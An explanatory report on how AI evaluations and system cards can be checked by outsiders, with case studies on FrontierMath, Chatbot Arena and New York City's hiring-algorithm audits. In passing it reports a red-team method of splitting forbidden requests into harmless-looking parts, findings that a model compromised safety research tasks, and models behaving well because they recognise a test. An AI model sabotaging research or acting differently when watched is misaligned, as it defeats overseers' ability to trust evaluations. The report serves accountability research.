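# Independent verification and public accountability for AI evaluations

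## What an AI evaluation is and what it means to verify one

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, with a method and a reported result. Developers, meaning here the companies that build the most capable systems, run many of these tests themselves. They publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Customers, insurers and regulators then rely on figures that hardly any of them can check. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complaining that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

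An evaluator is a person or organization that tests a model, and a third-party evaluator is one outside the developer. An audit is broader than a test. The auditor checks a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. A result is reproducible if another party gets the same result using the same model, test and settings. A claim is independently verified when a party that chooses its own methods, and does not gain from the claim being true, confirms it. Public accountability means that the public can learn what the verifier found and that someone must answer for it.

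Sources define "verification" differently. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, uses the word only for checking that a product meets its specification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for confirming that a particular claim is true.

### From the model to the published sentence

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) makes a typical claim, that the model responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests on claude.ai, the company's consumer chat service. Six links connect that figure to the model, and an outsider would need something different to check each one.

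The first is the version of the model. Developers save many snapshots during training and keep variants, including "helpful-only" ones without safeguards. Anthropic tested the final snapshot, but with its extra production safeguards switched off and with a "near-final" system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives the model before the user types anything). An outsider would need the same snapshot, the same prompt and proof that the service delivers both. That proof is hard to get. Brundage and colleagues report that providers under heavy load sometimes substitute weaker or compressed models without telling anyone. With Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, the substitution was visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering instead on roughly 8% of tasks, and each tester had to decide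 whether to count those answers.

Anthropic used test prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages, but the passage that reports the score doesn't include the prompts or their number. A set full of easy prompts would produce a high score, so a checker would also want either the whole list or a random sample with an explanation of how the company chose the prompts.

The harness is the software, tools, prompts and computing budget placed around a model during a test. A test that asks a single typed question needs little harness, but the harness can still affect the result. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% when tested with no system prompt through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. The share of harmful answers was 5.33% instead of 0.47%, more than eleven times as high.

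Harness effects can be larger for agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, under one harness and 55.4% under another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Changing the harness can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between harnesses in ranking the same models was 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on another, though the lower estimate is very uncertain. Checking an agent's score therefore requires the harness itself, along with its settings and budget.

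Then someone has to score the answers. Anthropic counts a response as harmless if it did not facilitate the requested harm, which leaves room for judgement. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and it flagged many such answers even when they discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have given the same transcripts a higher score, so a checker needs the transcripts, the marking rules and the grader.

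Scoring can also change after publication. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% when a better filter caught three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. The company marked those answers wrong without rerunning the test, and it rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup.

A developer also chooses which runs to report and how to group them. The 99.53% is an overall figure for single exchanges. On child safety, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests through the API, but it behaved appropriately in 84% of longer conversations, in which a simulated user steers gradually towards harm. On claude.ai, the figure for longer conversations was 100%. Anthropic published all of these numbers, but readers can't see whether it left out other runs. A checker would need a complete log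 to find out, and preferably a plan registered before testing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and found no such plan on record for any of them.

The last link is the wording of the system card. To check it, a reader needs dated versions and a way to trace each sentence to a result. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected it two days later. The corrections included several figures that carried the wrong model's name. Misleading emphasis is harder to correct. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a Norwegian research laboratory, found that the card put bad news under a reassuring headline. Readers had to go further into the text to learn that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing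 body, had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula also judged that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores, because these depended on internal harnesses, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public API does not offer. It found similar limits in the cards of OpenAI and Google.

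### Repeating a test, judging it, and checking the company

People use "verified" to mean three different things. The first is that someone reran the test and got the same number. Published results seldom include enough detail to do even this. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, such as the maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' reports included on average 0% of these settings and the outsiders' reports 16.6%. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In just over half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since the 5% threshold doesn't adjust for sampling error, but nobody can tell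 how much without the missing settings.

A test can give the same number every time and still measure the wrong thing. NIST therefore treats reliability (whether results are consistent) separately from validity (whether the test measures what it is meant to). Fable 5.1's score of 99.53% on the harmless-response test covers single requests that are plainly harmful, and a determined attacker need not make any. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack the model's cybersecurity safeguards, split forbidden tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In four sessions its testers produced a working exploit, though only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Rerunning the harmless-response test would not have revealed this. Judging validity requires subject experts and evidence of how the system behaves in use. The 2026 International AI Safety Report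 found that current tests often do not predict real-world performance, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

Checking whether a company does what it says is a separate task that requires records and interviews. Testing the model can't show whether Anthropic turned the production safeguards on, whether the near-final prompt became the final one, or whether staff followed the company's own safety policy before release. Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessors rarely attempt this kind of confirmation, partly because companies' claims are often too vague to confirm.

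### What an outsider can see

With black-box access, an evaluator can only put questions to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) or the probabilities behind its choice of words. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model itself, including its weights (the numbers produced by training) and its internal activity as it handles a question. Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs, internal documents and special versions of the model.

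An evaluator who had the prompts and the marking rules could rerun Anthropic's test with only black-box access. That access would not be enough to find out whether the model behaved well because it had recognised a test, and it does not help verify the company's conduct. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party evaluators had only black-box access in January 2026. Researchers have begun to run experiments on how much each further layer of access would add.

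Developers have some good reasons not to share more. Model weights and training methods are trade secrets. Some details are hazardous, since a full account of how a model could assist with a biological weapon would help anyone who wanted one. Test questions lose their value once published, because later models may be trained on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme NIST has started to evaluate models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that interpret images.

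Even a willing developer cannot remove every obstacle to verification. Models can change, sometimes during a test, or become unavailable. In 2026 an emergency US export-control directive led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, and outsiders could not repeat any evaluation of them during the shutdown. Thorough work is also expensive, and evaluators usually have a few weeks at most, often only days, and a fraction of the developer's computing power. Evaluators also have a reason to soften a bad finding, because they hope to get access to the next model and may be paid by the developer.

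### The precedent of the paid auditor

Accountants have worked under the same conflict of interest since the nineteenth century, because the company whose books they audit also pays them. Their opinion on whether the accounts are sound still has value. Investors trust an auditor's signature only as long as they believe the auditor would refuse to sign false accounts, so a firm that signs anything soon loses its business. Professional standards set out what evidence the firm must gather, and regulators can discipline it. The auditor examines the confidential books and the public sees the conclusion, so the books can be checked without being published. Brundage and colleagues would apply this arrangement to AI, with the system card in place of the financial statement.

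The arrangement failed badly at Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A hostile audit would have put the consulting fees at risk as well as the audit fee, and Andersen was auditing work that it had helped to design. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted some combinations of auditing and consulting and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. The reform helped only in part. Clients still pay their auditors, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised firms for following checklists and missing larger problems. Brundage and colleagues also cite the later scandal at Wirecard, a German payments company, as a case of auditors depending too heavily on large clients.

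Auditing also has an "expectations gap". The public tends to take a clean audit as proof that there was no fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a weak record of catching deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to state how much confidence they support, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems or certify products, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm for auditing somewhat. Accountants also have long-settled standards to audit against, whereas consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's 2026 *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

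### Six questions for any arrangement

Whether a check on an AI developer deserves trust depends largely on the answers to six questions.

1. Who chooses the evaluator? A developer with a free choice can shop for a lenient one.
2. Who pays? The size of the fee matters less than what else the evaluator stands to lose, as Andersen's consulting income showed.
3. What access does the evaluator get? This limits which claims it can check at all.
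4. Who controls publication? An evaluator has editorial independence if it decides what its report says and whether the report appears. Most evaluations take place under confidential contracts, so the public seldom knows who had the last word.
5. Could another party repeat the work? If not, the public has to trust the evaluator in place of the developer.
6. What does a bad finding lead to? It may bring a fine, a delay or a repair, or nothing. Through the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses less often than any of the four earlier Claude models in Anthropic's comparison. The company released it all the same, explaining that the system prompt on claude.ai substantially reduces the problem.

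## Benchmark scores that outsiders could not reproduce: FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It is the easiest outside check on a developer, since anyone with the tasks and access to the model can rerun the test. Two of the best-known benchmarks failed to provide that check in 2024 and 2025. On FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI announced a score two and a half times the one the benchmark's makers later measured. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from users' votes, Meta entered an unreleased version of its model.

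### Who owned the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, announced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours to solve. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check. Epoch published only a few of the problems so that developers could not train their models on the rest.

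OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath problems and had access to them, although many readers and many of the mathematicians had assumed that no developer did. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns all of them and has the solutions to all but 50. Those 50 were to form a held-out set, meaning test material kept back from the developer, although OpenAI would still receive the questions. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI therefore decides whether a third organization can repeat Epoch's work.

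OpenAI also decided when the public would learn of its role. Epoch asked for permission to name its sponsor before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 on 20 December. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch's paper had not mentioned the company. It added that contributors had signed confidentiality agreements without knowing who would see their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the institute had told some contributors that an AI lab was providing funding, without naming the lab, and should have "negotiated harder" for openness. Epoch later conceded that its contract had not prevented it from telling every contributor that the sponsor was an AI company.

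Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Several commenters thought this did not address the larger risk. A developer that holds a test can score each experimental version of a model on it and keep whatever changes raise the score, which gradually fits the model to the test without any training on the answers. The held-out set was the safeguard against this. Besiroglu's reply described the set as if it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's result was legitimate but said Epoch "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

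### A quarter of the problems or a tenth

In the December presentation, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing spent on each answer. No model available at the time solved more than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, dates Epoch's own results to 18 April, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports Epoch's score for the released model as around 10%. OpenAI's announcement had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, but the higher one made the headlines.

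Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between OpenAI's score of 25% and Epoch AI's score of 10%. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem drawn from a large pool, its score on *n* problems has a standard error, the typical size of the variation due to luck, of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used the November 2024 edition, with 180 problems, while Epoch used 290 from February 2025. A score of 25% on 180 problems has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, and a score of 10% on 290 has one of 1.8. The difference between the scores therefore has a standard error of √(3.2² + 1.8²), or 3.7 points. The observed difference of 15 points is about four times that, and luck alone would produce such a gap roughly once in 20,000 comparisons. Epoch doesn't know that OpenAI used 180 problems, but OpenAI would have to have used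 only about 35 for the gap to shrink to two standard errors.

The newer edition may have been harder, but a change of problems could account for the whole gap only in an extreme case, or if Epoch had replaced many of the original 180 problems. A model that scored 25% in December solved 45 of those 180. Suppose the newer edition dropped at most ten of them, the ones Epoch had made public. Even if the model had solved all ten and then failed every problem that Epoch added, it would still have solved 35 of the 290 problems in the newer edition, or 12%.

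ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December preview. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and gave it less computing per answer. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds reasoning puzzles, had tested both models on the same puzzle set. The preview solved 76% at its lower computing setting and 88% at its higher one, while the released model solved 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. This is the best evidence that the change of model and computing budget mattered, because the tester and the puzzles stayed the same, but it probably overstates the effect. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the puzzle dataset and had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles.

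Results for a smaller model, o3-mini, suggest that the harness and the computing budget mattered too. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath when it could run Python code, while Epoch measured 11%. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer said that he had seen the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run, and that it was extremely long and used the extra room to catch mistakes and backtrack. He was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. Epoch's limits may also have held some models back. In November 2025 it raised its budget tenfold, to a million tokens (fragments of words) per problem, because models kept running out. Its test of o3 presumably ran under the old limit.

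OpenAI's 25% score was probably accurate for an unreleased model run with a compute budget that outsiders were not offered. Training on the answers is a poor explanation for the gap between that score and the released model's, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems that Epoch used in April, and that model still failed about nine in ten of them.

Readers faced a similar difficulty in September 2026, when OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave three successive scores for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post and found 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%, while Astra's own score stayed at 97.6%. By then Tier 4 had 41 unpublished problems, according to the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, so each problem was worth 2.4 points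 and the three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. The standard error at 83% is nearly six points, so all three could be fair measurements of one model. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model snapshot, the harness and the particular run.

ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a later set of its puzzles, and measured 63% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with an especially powerful one. OpenAI reported 99.99% in its post. Noise can't explain the gap between 63% and the other two scores.

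### Llama 4 and the best of 27

Chatbot Arena evaluates models using visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for a win over a strong opponent than over a weak one. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 20 points wins about 53% of their contests.

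In April 2025 Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that users were puzzled because the model seemed no better than those ranked below it. The ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had adapted to please human voters, not the version it released. Willison (2025) reproduces the Arena operators' statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customized model. The operators published more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection, added the released version to the ranking and changed their rules. Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results.

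Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described a practice that could distort scores even when the ranked model was the one released. Arena let companies test unreleased variants under false names and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. The researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the site and counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

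Choosing the best of many scores tends to overstate performance because each score contains some luck. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variant has a 97.72% chance of scoring less than 20 points above its true level, so the chance that all 27 do so is 0.9772²⁷, or about 54%. In the remaining 46% of cases, the best score is more than 20 points too high. The average excess over all cases is almost exactly 20 points, compared with zero for a company that enters one model and keeps its score.

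An error of 10 points in a Chatbot Arena score is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of roughly plus or minus 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. Four other models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

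LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. Noise does no systematic harm when everyone reports one score, but a company that can collect many scores and discard the low ones gains an advantage from it.

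Their second argument is stronger. Votes keep arriving after release, and the new votes have no selection effect, so the excess shrinks. They estimate that it is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it falls towards zero as more votes arrive. This is consistent with the calculation above. More votes reduce the error on each variant's score, and if that error were about 5 points instead of 10, the best of 50 equal variants would be 11 points too high. The practice therefore has its largest effect at launch, when the press reports the ranking.

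LMArena also objected to a simulation in the paper because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants themselves. The paper reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Gains that large would require variants that differ by far more than measurement error, and a company that picks the best of several truly different models has, to some extent, found a better model. LMArena says that helping companies do this is the purpose of a good benchmark. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence of the bias than the simulation, even though it involved only two entries.

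The two sides counted open models differently. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% of Arena's data, and LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9%. The researchers had put models whose weights anyone can download but whose training data or code remains closed in a separate category, which made up another 29.7%. Their two figures total 38.6%, close to LMArena's. The sides also disagreed over whether the policy on private tests was secret. LMArena had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and said that any company could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. The researchers believed that only some companies knew this.

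Companies get data as well as scores from private entries, since they see the requests that visitors send to their models. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test called Arena-Hard, compared with 23.5% for a model trained without Arena data. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

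The researchers wanted Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit each company to a few variants at a time, perhaps three. LMArena instead planned to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, and only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A company could therefore test ten without getting the label. With the same 10-point error, the best of ten equal variants would score about 15 points too high, compared with about 8 under a limit of three.

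### Reporting the whole set-up

Both disputes would have been shorter if the first announcement had specified the model, harness, budget, tasks and number of attempts. The missing details are often basic. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the system card for GPT-6 Astra did not even give the number of questions in OpenAI's internal test of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Without that number, nobody can calculate a standard error. The launch post had put Astra's rate at 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again.

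Reporting standards are meant to make such omissions visible by listing what a report must contain. STREAM, for example, covers how evaluations are reported in the documents that developers publish with their models. Governments have begun to write guidance as well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, asks third-party evaluators to record each change they make to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Had developers followed that rule for FrontierMath and Arena, they would have disclosed the favourable settings and the discarded variants. But the guidance is addressed to outside evaluators and does not cover developers' own announcements. It also excludes most of the problems specific to testing agents, where the harness matters most.

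The guidance recommends using the same scoring rules for every model but choosing prompts and settings to suit the question the evaluation is meant to answer. It therefore rejects making everyone use the same harness. Someone choosing between products wants to know how they perform under equal and ordinary conditions, while someone worried about a dangerous ability wants to know the most that a model can do, which a poorly suited prompt would hide. On this view, ARC Prize was right to publish both of Astra's scores, 63% and 99.9%, because they answer different questions.

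OpenAI has taken a similar position. Its playbook for third-party evaluations, published on 29 May 2026, treats performance as a product of both the model and the harness, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private verifiers, welcomed the playbook as support for testing complete systems. The principle is sound, but it makes a developer's best score harder to check, because the most effective harness is often the developer's own and outsiders can't run it.

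Independent reruns with published logs avoid this problem. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs agents itself and shares the records, so readers can see what an agent did as well as its score. Epoch now publishes its prompt, its code, its token limits and a dated list of changes to FrontierMath. It also reports failures in its own tests. When it tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked such problems wrong. xAI paid for that evaluation, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full editorial independence, which were much better terms than it had accepted from OpenAI a year earlier. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, would like developers to disclose changes too, by stating what is different whenever they revise a score.

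### Secret questions and open ones

It is still unclear whether outsiders should see the questions. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, as the ARC puzzles did, but if the questions stay secret, the public has to trust whoever wrote them.

FrontierMath shows how that trust can be misplaced. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Few people outside Epoch and OpenAI had been in a position to notice them. By the time Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, it had changed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose while the ranking stayed much the same. The old scores were therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they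 could do.

Mistakes can go unnoticed even in published problems. The first public example problem contained a formula that made no sense, and nobody told Epoch for four months. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who wrote *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, found the mistake in five minutes. He also complained that people who can't see the problems can't tell what a score means. After the December announcement, Glazer had expected o3 to "crush" the Olympiad. But the medallist knew of no recent Olympiad problem that the publicly available o3-mini could solve, although it had scored 32% in OpenAI's own test.

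The questions are also hard to keep secret once testing starts. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the questions pass through those computers and may remain in the logs. For this reason, Epoch ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through a separate hosting firm. Secure hardware might one day prove which test ran on which model without revealing the questions.

Under NIST's blind-data programme, launched in July 2026, a public body with no model to sell holds the test questions. This corrects the worst feature of the FrontierMath arrangement, in which one of the companies being tested owned the test. According to PYMNTS, researchers can contribute datasets and learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models for comparison with their rivals under identical rules. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. But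 participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. The first of four phases also admits only a few outside models, and NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not predict performance elsewhere.

Glazer now doubts that keeping FrontierMath secret is worth the trouble of explaining results that nobody else can inspect. He has suggested collecting perhaps 30 new problems a month, testing every model on them at once and then publishing them. The problems would stay secret until the models had been tested, and anyone could inspect them afterwards, though someone would have to keep writing good ones. Epoch AI has also built a benchmark that doesn't depend on secrecy. *About FrontierMath* describes it as a collection of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, each chosen so that a computer can check a proposed solution. There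 is no answer for a developer to buy or a model to memorize, and a solution can be judged correct regardless of the harness and budget used to find it. This method works only for questions whose answers a computer can check, which excludes most of what people want to know about a model's safety.

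## Compulsory audits with public results: New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use software to screen job applicants to have it audited for bias by an outsider and to publish the results, whereas AI developers can choose whether to enter a benchmark and whether to let an outsider check the score. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city council passed it in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023. The law covers much narrower tools than general-purpose AI models, but it has been in force long enough to show how compulsory audits work in practice.

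### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools", which are programs based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that give a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening people for hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department's rules narrow this definition to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The law therefore does not cover an employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors.

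An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or in the outcome. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

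The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use and each failure to give notice counts as a separate violation.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer has broken discrimination law. It also ignores sample size. Luck alone would produce a gap of at least ten percentage points about one time in seven with 100 applicants of each sex, but almost never with 1,000 of each.

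Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer may keep using a tool that scores 0.75, or 0.3, as long as the audit is recent and the summary is online. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but different agencies enforce them.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it offers little evidence about lower-paid work. The students also could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

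The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was not covered, or might be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*, spending hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organizations. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

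Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the 116 audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among 386, but the findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first is a share of audits and the second a share of ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and every combination of the two contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had a 9-in-386 chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio (1 − (1 − 9/386)²³).

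### What the ratios leave out

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues found missing data in 83% of audits, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group. If *a* applicants are known to belong to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants have missing data, the group's true rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

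Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.17. If it rejected them all, the women's rate would be 360/1,200, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. On this second, extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share was 28%.

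For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. But few employers would advance half of their applicants, and a gap that is small at the median can be large near the top. For example, two groups of equal size might have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, with one curve centered a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of the higher group and 45% of the lower group would score above the median, for a ratio of 0.82, the only ratio the audit would report. If the employer interviewed only the top tenth of applicants, it would take 12.2% of the higher group and 7.8% of the lower group, for a ratio of 0.64.

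The rules also let an auditor pool data from different jobs and from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide bias completely. If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men for sales jobs, and the reverse for office jobs, the ratio within each job is 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 1.0 if women and men each apply in equal numbers for both kinds of job. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study which found that tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to share some results.

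Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and about 16% of reports did. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such a test will show no bias apart from chance differences, even if the tool is biased.

Auditors have limited power to do better. The law puts its duties on employers, but most employers rent their tools from vendors, who hold the training data and the model. An auditor hired by the employer often has access to neither. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear. Auditors told them they struggled to get the data they needed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide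 how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditing firm marked tools as having "passed" even where demographic data were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything.

### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises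 Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

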